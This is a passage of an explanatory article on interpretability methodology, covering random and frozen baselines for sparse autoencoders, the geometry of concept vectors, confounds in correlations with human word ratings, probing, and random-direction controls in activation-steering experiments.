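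Some of the ties in editing probably occurred because the test had stopped working. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE of this design scored 0.51 and the frozen versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE of another design explained none of the variance and predicted concepts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The layer 12 results are more informative because their scores are well above 0.5.

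Trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, but in only 21 on predicting a concept from one feature and 20 on editing. The comparisons covered two models, three layers and two SAE designs. Each used only three training runs per version, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good.

But an SAE can explain a lot of variance without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequently active, and the fourth recovered 43%. Beating a random baseline on explained variance therefore shows that an SAE learned something in training, but not that its individual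 features are real.

### Random categories and right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2B arranges concepts relative to each other, using the vectors from which it calculates how likely each token is to come next. They rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction, a step called whitening, and then calculated a vector for each concept. The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" was at right angles to the vector for "animal", and they found the same for other pairs of categories in which one contains the other. Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, formed the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

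In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same right angles and the same shapes. Animal categories also produced them when the researchers replaced the model's trained vectors with random ones. Words for joy were also at right angles to those for sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

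High dimensions explain much of this. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is a sum of $n$ products, each with a mean of zero and a variance of about $1/n^2$. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, and almost any two are nearly at right angles. Whitening brings the token vectors closer to this arrangement by removing the directions they share.

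Right angles between tokens then produce right angles between categories. Suppose the vectors for "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus" all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Let the parent category $p$ be the average of all four, and let the child category $c$ be the average of "toaster" and "penguin". Then

$$p \cdot c = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad p \cdot p = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

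and so $p \cdot (c - p) = 0$. The difference between child and parent is exactly at right angles to the parent, although the categories mean nothing. The same happens whenever the child's tokens are a subset of the parent's.

The polytopes need even less explanation. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Either exception would be very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions.

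Park, the first author of the original paper, agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and Park and coauthors added several in a new version. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random parent. The difference between child and parent was then no longer at right angles to the parent. Park argues from this that high dimensionality alone can't explain the original result.

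This is correct, but the objection about nonsense categories remains. If the random parent shares no tokens with the child, then $p \cdot c = 0$ and $p \cdot (c - p) = -\tfrac{1}{4}$, which gives a cosine of about −0.58 in the example. Meaningless tokens therefore produce right angles when one category contains the other but not when the two are unrelated, the same pattern Park reports for real categories. The containment comes from WordNet, the dictionary of word relations that the researchers used to define the categories, not from the model.

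Another new baseline shuffles the vectors among the tokens, which destroys their meaning but keeps the containment between categories. The arithmetic above implies that the right angles should largely survive this. Meaning should instead affect the cosines between categories that share no tokens, for example by making mammals closer to birds than to plants. In slides for a 2025 talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues compare the cosines between real category vectors with distances in WordNet, and show the cosines for shuffled vectors alongside. This is a much better test of whether the geometry reflects meaning than checking for right angles.

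The result for joy and sadness is also less odd than it looks, because the two vectors need not point in opposite directions. "Joy" and "sadness" are both nouns for emotions, so some contexts make both more likely as the next word.

The same objection doesn't apply to Kozlowski and Boutyline's finding that the cosines between 32 semantic axes follow the correlations between human ratings on the corresponding scales. Random axes in a high-dimensional space would have cosines near zero for every pair of scales, however strongly the human ratings correlate.

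### A valence axis that beat its controls

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, built a valence axis without human ratings from nine very short stories, eight about different emotions and one neutral. In the story for anger, a driver cuts you off in traffic and laughs. A model paraphrased each story 50 times, and the researchers averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over each story's paraphrases. The axis is the first principal component of the nine averages. This is a small version of the method that Sofroniew and colleagues used on 171 emotions in Claude.

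The researchers tested the axis on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. It scored 0.832 on AUC, the chance that a random positive sentence ranks above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. They then replaced every content word in the nine stories with an invented word, keeping the grammar and the function words, and built a new axis. The new axis scored about 0.52.

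Random directions scored about 0.51 on the reviews, and their correlations with lists of emotional words were about 0.10 in absolute value. On one of those lists, the valence axis's correlation had a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.78. The axis had a correlation of 0.70 with a large set of human valence ratings.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The 95% interval for the review score, 0.844 to 0.890, doesn't include 0.832. The paper also gives both 0.837 and 0.951 for a regression trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, so its claim that the axis matches such a regression is doubtful. But these discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between the axis and its controls.

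The nonsense stories make it unlikely that the axis comes from grammar, function words or the format of the stories. But a model may process nonsense in unusual ways, so nine ordinary stories that differed in something other than emotion would be a stricter control. The random directions rule out the possibility that most directions in this layer track sentiment.

Neither control can rule out that the axis tracks something that accompanies valence, such as a general vocabulary of praise and complaint. The story for inspiration contains "flawless" and "standing ovation", and film reviews are full of similar language. Replacing the content words removes this vocabulary along with the emotion, and a random direction has no particular connection to either. An axis that tracked only this vocabulary would therefore beat both controls by about as much as one that tracked valence.

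Radwan and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common. They used the same method to build axes for 20 other concepts, including fear, sarcasm, urgency and concreteness, and tested every axis on new stories about every concept. The axes had an average AUC of 0.97 on their own concepts and 0.83 on the others. The researchers interpret this gap as evidence that the axes are specific to their concepts. The axes are somewhat specific, but 0.83 is high for the wrong axis, even allowing for the fact that the researchers flipped each axis to whichever orientation scored better. On the stories about concreteness, axes for other concepts averaged 0.94, so a high score on those stories is very weak evidence that an axis encodes concreteness.

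The method does not work for every quality. An arousal axis built the same way had a correlation of at most 0.18 with human arousal ratings.

The valence axis also holds only a small part of the sentiment information in the model's activations. A probe using all of the activations scored 0.909 on the reviews, and 0.907 after the researchers removed the axis and retrained the probe. This drop was tiny, though significantly larger than the drop from removing a random direction.

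One of the highest correlations in the study by Radwan and colleagues did not pass its random control. They examined 36 networks trained to recognise emotions from EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Networks whose main internal component followed the valence axis more closely were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.885. By an ordinary significance test, the odds of this happening by chance were less than one in a trillion. But when the researchers replaced the valence axis with each of 1,000 random directions, the correlations ranged from −0.95 to 0.95, and 6.5% were at least 0.885.

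This is probably because the 36 networks come from two families. Networks in one family were less accurate and followed the axis weakly, while most networks in the other were more accurate and followed it more closely. Any direction that the more accurate family happens to follow more closely will produce a high correlation, so the 36 networks provide little more evidence than two would. The correlation of 0.885 is therefore unconvincing, whereas a random direction is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.70 with thousands of word ratings.

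### Which scores separate real features from random ones

A score can distinguish a real direction from a random one only if it changes noticeably when the direction does. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues provides a way to measure this. They raised the minimum cosine between each decoder direction and its random start from 0.8 to 0.95. Training can then choose only a smaller component perpendicular to the start, which is at most 0.31 of the direction's length instead of 0.60.

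| Score | Cosine of at least 0.8 | Cosine of at least 0.95 | Drop | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.785 | 0.691 | 0.094 | 0.001 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.659 | 0.637 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Editing facts | 0.728 | 0.681 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

Halving the learned part of every direction reduced explained variance by much more than the difference between training runs. The concept-prediction score fell by less than two runs of the same SAE would probably differ, so a researcher who saw only that score could not tell how much of the directions the SAE had learned.

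It also matters whether the researcher fixes the target in advance. Radwan and colleagues' axis had to rank film reviews by labels that other people had already given them, which a random direction could do only by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could accept any pattern, so a direction succeeded if its top sentences had anything in common. A fairer test of unit 221 would be to write down "questions about the meaning of songs" after reading the Quora sentences, then check whether that description predicts what activates the unit in Wikipedia.

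Random features benefit similarly from a search for the best one. If the correlations of random directions with a word list average 0.10 in size and roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.125. The best of 16,000 would then be about four standard deviations from zero, at around 0.5. That is much higher than the 0.16 expected from the best of 16,000 unrelated features across 751 words, because random directions pick up some of the model's real information.

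Chlapanis and colleagues' best SAE features, which mostly correlate with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, are therefore less impressive than a comparison with 0.16 suggests. The 0.5 estimate is rough because it comes from a different model, covers only valence, and SAE features are not simple directions. Training an SAE with a frozen encoder on the same layer and searching its features in the same way would give the right baseline.

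## What follows when a meaningless control correlates as well

Suppose a feature inside a model correlates with people's abstractness ratings at 0.42, and letter count then turns out to correlate with the ratings at 0.42 too. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. The same analysis gives a meaningless feature the same score.
2. A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
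3. Since a meaningless feature scores 0.42, a score of 0.42 is just as likely when the claim is false.
4. The score is therefore no evidence that the model's feature encodes abstractness.

The rule about evidence is sound. If $C$ is the claim and $S$ is the score, probability theory gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}$$

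If the last fraction is 1, the score leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

One meaningless feature isn't enough to estimate how likely the score would be if the claim were false. Suppose the claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and a feature that encodes abstractness would reach 0.42 in 80% of cases. If half of the features that don't encode abstractness would also reach 0.42, the score raises the chance only to 29%. If one in 20 would, it raises the chance to 80%. Letter count shows that a feature can reach 0.42 without encoding abstractness, but it doesn't show how many do, because someone picked it for being likely to correlate. A large set of random directions, or of axes built from random words, gives a much better estimate.

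### Equal scores with different causes

Letter count is a serious rival explanation only if the model's feature correlates with letter count or something closely related to it. Suppose the feature and letter count each correlate with abstractness ratings at 0.42. If they don't correlate with each other, length explains none of the feature's score, and a regression on both would correlate with the ratings at 0.59. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, that regression would reach only 0.43, so the feature adds almost nothing to letter count. Comparing the two 0.42 scores can't distinguish between these cases.

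The sceptic also assumes that the control is unrelated to the quality, which is doubtful for random directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested how well a single direction can detect concepts in a model's activations across 11 tasks, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. At the best layer for each task, random directions were right 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Picking the best of a few dozen layers would raise the accuracy of guessing only to around 60%, so the random directions clearly contained information about the concepts. Directions fitted to the concepts were right 98% to 99% of the time.

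The small gap between the fitted and random directions at the best layer shows that these concepts are easy to read there, even along a random direction. It doesn't show that the fitted directions fail to encode them. Averaged over all layers, the fitted directions scored 93% to 97% and the random ones 66% to 68%.

A claim about what a feature encodes also usually predicts more than a single correlation. A feature that encodes abstractness should rank "truth" above "refrigerator", whereas letter count does the opposite. A researcher could also build a list in which half the long words and half the short words are abstract. On that list, a feature that encodes abstractness should still correlate with it, while letter count would correlate at about zero, even if the two were tied on ordinary vocabulary.

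When a suitable control scores as well as the real feature, the claim can't be inferred from the score. The claim may still be true, and other evidence may support it. For example, Herasimchyk and colleagues' letter counts undermine the high correlation within words as evidence, but not the one that Chersoni and colleagues found across words.

### Adjusting for a shared cause

Partial correlation tests whether a suspected shared cause explains a correlation. The researcher predicts both variables from the suspected cause, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. In the list of half nouns and half verbs, word class correlates at 0.7 with letter count and at 0.6 with abstractness, and it produces the whole correlation of 0.42 between them. Adjusting for word class therefore leaves nothing:

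$$\frac{0.42 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.6^2)}} = 0$$

This works only if the researcher measures word class without error. Suppose the labels come from a program that gets about one word in twelve wrong, which is easy to do when "walk" can be a noun or a verb. The labels then have a reliability of about 0.7, and every correlation with them shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.7}$. The correlation with letter count becomes 0.59 and the correlation with abstractness 0.50, so the adjustment gives

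$$\frac{0.42 - 0.7 \times 0.42}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.343)(1 - 0.252)}} \approx 0.18$$

A correlation of 0.18 is statistically significant in a sample of more than about 120 words, so the researcher would falsely report that letter count predicts abstractness even after controlling for word class.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Adjusting for the recorded temperature left a correlation of −0.02.

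More data makes this error more likely, because a larger sample makes even a small leftover correlation significant. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example with 30,000 observations, true correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4. In that example, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 76% of the time. Even with a reliability of 0.8, it gives them 25% of the time. Studies of word ratings often use thousands of words, so a significant partial correlation is weak evidence unless the control variables are very reliable.

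Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that account for measurement error. If nobody knows the reliability of a control variable, they suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values. In the word-class example, the partial correlation would be 0.14 if the labels' reliability were 0.9, 0.08 if it were 0.8, and zero if it were 0.7. Readers can then judge how reliable the labels are likely to be.

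Letter count has no measurement error, but it often stands in for something else, such as word class, which it measures imprecisely. For example, a unit in the model might respond only to word class and correlate with it at 0.8. The unit might correlate with abstractness at 0.48 and with letter count at 0.56. Its correlation with abstractness would still be 0.33 after adjusting for letter count, and letter count would still correlate with abstractness at 0.21 after adjusting for the unit. Both reflect only word class, but it would be natural to conclude from these results that they reflect different things about abstractness. Westfall and Yarkoni show that this mistake is common too. With 300 observations and two measures of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, both measures can appear to make separate contributions more than 65% of the time.

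### Adjusting away the quality itself

A researcher can also adjust for too much. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people sets of three German nouns and asked which was the odd one out. They used the 9,880 choices to calculate how similar people find each pair of 40 nouns, then compared these similarities with those between the nouns' embeddings in five models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older kind of embedding.

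They then used a regression to predict each embedding from the noun's concreteness and subtracted the prediction. This reduced the correlation with people's judgments by 20.6% on average. The largest reduction was 26%, for word2vec, whose correlation fell from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word length, frequency or similarity in spelling never changed a correlation by more than 7.6%.

If Iaia and colleagues had treated concreteness as a nuisance, they would have removed about a fifth of the agreement between people and models. But whether a noun names something one can touch is part of its meaning. Concreteness should stay in when the claim is that models and people find the same words similar in meaning, and come out when the claim is the narrower one that they agree on something beyond the difference between concrete and abstract words. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*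 says that what counts as a confound is "not dictated by the data but by the question at hand", and warns that adjusting for many confounds at once may remove the signal of interest entirely.

The small effect of word length in this study is weak evidence about other word lists. Iaia and colleagues chose mostly nouns of similar length, and they suggest this may be why length had little effect. Their significance tests appear to treat the 780 pairs of nouns as independent, although all the pairs come from the same 40 nouns. The smallest changes they count as significant may therefore be due to chance, but the drop for concreteness appeared in all five models.

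It is especially easy to adjust for too much when rating scales overlap. Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.93 for these 40 nouns. If a feature tracked only concreteness and correlated with the concreteness ratings at 0.7, adjusting for imageability would reduce that correlation to about 0.34, which is barely significant with 40 words. Someone who adjusted for imageability as a precaution could easily dismiss a feature that does encode concreteness.

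Adjusting for the age at which people learn a word carries a similar risk, because concreteness may partly determine that age. Researchers can't tell from the correlations which variable affects the other, so they should report results both with and without adjusting for such a variable.

### Measuring the gain over a control

A better measure is how much the feature improves predictions for held-out words when the control variables are already in the regression, since equal scores and a leftover partial correlation are both weak evidence. In Charbonnier and Wartena's concreteness results, word endings and parts of speech gave a correlation of 0.604 on held-out words, and adding embeddings raised it to 0.911. Squaring these correlations gives 36% and 83% of variance explained, so the embeddings added about 47 percentage points. Embeddings therefore contain much information about concreteness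 that those endings and word classes do not.

The gain in variance explained still depends on which controls the researcher includes. The unit that responds only to word class would raise the variance explained from 18% to 26% when added to letter count, but would add nothing to accurate word-class labels, which explain 36% on their own.

The feature's gain over the control also needs its own uncertainty interval. With 45 words, a feature's correlation of 0.35 with the ratings is significant and a control's correlation of 0.25 is not. But if the feature and the control correlate with each other at 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.17 to 0.37, so the control may well be the better predictor. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, when researchers conclude that one measure is better because it is significant and another is not, the error rate typically peaks between 50%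 and 65%.

More words help, though often less than one might expect. With 360 words, as many as Kozlowski and Boutyline used, a researcher might find a correlation of 0.48 for the word-class unit and 0.42 for letter count. Both are far above the 5% threshold of 0.10, but the interval for their difference runs from −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero. Tests such as the Williams test, which Iaia and colleagues used, compare two correlations that involve the same ratings. For a gain on held-out words, the researcher can instead resample the test words many times, recalculate the gain each time and report the middle 95% of the results. If the list contains many near-synonyms, the researcher should resample whole families of words.

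"No significant gain" could describe two different results. If the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the feature adds almost nothing to the controls on these words, but if it runs from −0.15 to 0.20, the study is too small to answer the question.

### Readable information and used information

Even a large gain on held-out words shows only that the information can be read from the model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can find a property that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to recover the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal numbers.

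In one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 81.0% of the time when training had made tense useless and 81.1% when it had not. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings the researchers started from. When they used random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, which was still better than guessing. Accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

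In an artificial version, the task was to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. This letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it in the networks well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, possibly because of their limited capacity. These were simple networks, not large language models, but the result shows that a probe can detect a property that a network doesn't need for its task.

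Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence they have. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested, but can't conclude from it that they have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

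### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a feature influences a model's output by changing the model's activations along that feature and observing what it then writes. Chlapanis and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with the SAE features that best matched human ratings, while the model listed properties of abstract nouns. They held each feature at a fixed high value, usually twice its typical activity for the noun that activated it most. The expected category of properties grew every time.

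| Feature steered | Category of properties counted | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensorimotor | +5.3 |
| Motor | Sensorimotor | +4.7 |
| Emotions and inner states | Internal states | +9.4 |
| Social | Social | +14.7 |
| Magnitude | Verbal associations | +1.7 |

These results support the labels to some extent. If steering with meaningless features raised and lowered each share equally often, all five changes would be increases about 3% of the time. However, the shares add up to 100%, so any steering that changes them must raise at least one. Chlapanis and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features. Such a comparison would show whether an increase of 1.7 or 5 points is unusual. The sizes of the increases also aren't a fair way to rank the features, because the steering strength varied. For emotions and inner states, the researchers had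 to halve it because the model had stopped following instructions properly.

Kozlowski and Boutyline steered individual words along their semantic axes. For example, they asked a model whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard" while moving the activations for "piano" towards "beautiful". Each push was a third as long as the word's activation vector. They changed only the activations at the word itself, so the steering could affect the answer only through how the model processed "piano". Steering towards one end of an axis also changed the answers on other scales, and these changes were larger for axes that pointed in similar directions.

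Simple geometry predicts this pattern. If $w$ is the word's vector, moving it by a third of its length along a direction $f$ changes its position along another direction $g$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, \lVert w \rVert \cos(f, g)$$

If the model's answer about softness depends on the word's position along the soft–hard axis, the spillover should be proportional to the cosine. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these positions influence the model's answers, but it provides much less support for the axes' labels. If both axes consisted partly of general goodness, steering along one would shift answers on the other in proportion to the goodness they share, and the spillovers would follow the cosines just as well.

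The experiment also shows that models with similar correlations to human ratings can respond very differently to steering. The correlations between word positions and human ratings were only slightly lower in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but steering had about a tenth of the effect in the larger model, even on the scale it targeted.

Sun and colleagues found something like the reverse for arousal. The positions of single words along the arousal axis correlated with human ratings at no more than 0.23. But when Llama 3.1 8B answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, steering towards high arousal raised the arousal of its text by up to 0.50 on a five-point scale, as scored by another model. Steering towards low arousal lowered it by only 0.16. Valence steering shifted valence by about 0.75 in either direction, and it raised arousal in both directions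 too. They note that people tend to find both very pleasant and very unpleasant language more arousing.

### Random directions in steering experiments

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will disrupt its output whatever the vector means, so steering experiments need meaningless controls as much as correlations do. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the OLMo language model towards and away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, a random direction reduced social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. If the only comparison had been with the unsteered model, these reductions would have looked like a meaningful effect.

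The direction taken from a probe had a much larger effect. At the lower of those strengths, it produced 23.7 points more social events than the random direction when steering towards them, and 17.8 points fewer when steering away. The study used only one random direction, so it can't show how much random directions differ.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) has a larger set of controls. It steered with the average difference between a model's activations on paired examples of opposite behaviour, at 109 combinations of settings. The average gain in the intended direction was 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. Directions from shuffled labels and directions matched for how much they disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts also had almost no effect. But at more than a quarter of the settings, the real directions did not beat the top 2.5% of the 20 random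 vectors tested there, so a single successful example of steering may be unrepresentative.

Flexible fitting can make random directions much more effective. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steering along random directions with a fixed strength gave an average accuracy of 23% to 36% across 11 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 51% to 74% for fitted directions. When the system was trained to adjust the strength at each layer according to the context, the averages rose to 47% to 72% for random directions and 59% to 88% for fitted ones. Random directions were competitive with fitted ones on six of the 11 tasks. Training made directions with no chosen meaning useful, much as a probe with many weights can fit meaningless ratings, so a fair control has to receive the same training as the real direction.

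The choice of random direction also matters, and *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds. Fully random vectors match the real direction only in length, and mostly point where the model's activations vary little. Vectors drawn from the eight directions in which activations vary most are probably harder for the real direction to outperform. The third kind averages the paired differences $d_i$ that produced the real direction, after flipping the sign of each at random.

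Sign-flipped directions can still resemble the real direction. Suppose each difference $d_i$ consists of a part common to all the pairs and an unrelated part of the same length. The flips shrink both parts of the average by about the same amount, and rescaling the average to its original length restores them. Half of such directions would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.56 with the real one, however many pairs there are. If a sign-flipped direction steers the model successfully, that may be because it still contains much of the real direction.

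Another useful control is a vector for a different task, the steering counterpart of a wrong-scale control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes this control alongside random vectors. It also tests steering at the size of the natural difference between the model's activations on different prompts. If a direction works only at many times that size, the result is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

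### Influence and meaning

A direction can outperform every random control and still not have the meaning its label suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured how much steering shifted models towards the intended answer, relative to five random vectors of the same length. The average effect was 4.94 standard deviations with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels should have made little difference if the steering followed only the meaning of the answers, and should have changed the sign of the effect if it followed only the labels. An average of zero suggests a mixture of the two, which comparisons with random vectors under the original labels would not have revealed.

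Sun and colleagues propose a similar explanation, which they call "lexical mediation", for some of their own results. Steering along the valence and arousal axes also changed how often models refused requests and how often they agreed with a user's stated opinion, while steering along nine random directions had almost no effect. Refusals tend to contain words such as "can't" and "sorry", while helpful answers often begin with "Here" or "Yes". The vectors the model uses to calculate the probabilities of these words lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane. Moving the activations along an axis therefore makes some of these words more likely and others less, and the rest of the answer follows from them.

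As a test, Sun and colleagues froze the model's scores for 21 such words at their initial values while it wrote each answer. Refusals became much rarer, whereas freezing the scores for 21 random words made no difference. This is good evidence that the words matter for refusing. It is weaker evidence that steering works through them, because steering still increased refusals when the scores were frozen. However, the frozen scores may already have reflected the steering, which would fit that explanation. Sun and colleagues don't claim that steering works only through these words.

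If lexical mediation is right, an "arousal" axis can change a model's behaviour because it happens to line up with a few common words. The steering effect would be real and the random controls would rightly show no effect, but neither result would establish that the model treats the situation as calmer or more exciting. It is also slightly puzzling that the random controls had no effect, since three of the nine lay in the valence–arousal plane and would normally overlap substantially with the arousal axis.

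*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates reading, influence, use and meaning in a single experiment. Language models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps ahead. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activations after good and bad outcomes as a candidate valence direction.

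In Qwen3-4B, pushing the activations along this direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while pushing them equally far along each of eight random directions changed at most 1%, so the direction had an influence of its own. But the model hardly seemed to depend on it. Announcements of good and bad outcomes normally led to different moves, and removing the direction from the activations at the same layer only reduced a measure of this difference from 0.313 to 0.303.

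Li and colleagues also tested whether the direction encodes good and bad outcomes. If it does, it should give the same reading for the same outcome, however the model learned of it. When they edited only the earlier announcement in the transcripts, so that it named the opposite kind of tile, the average readings for good and bad outcomes swapped one turn after the wind. When they instead edited the report of where the model had landed, the gap between the readings shrank by only 18%. The readings depended much more on what the model had been told to expect than on what had happened to it. Steering alone could not have shown this, because pushing the activations along the direction would change the model's moves under either interpretation.
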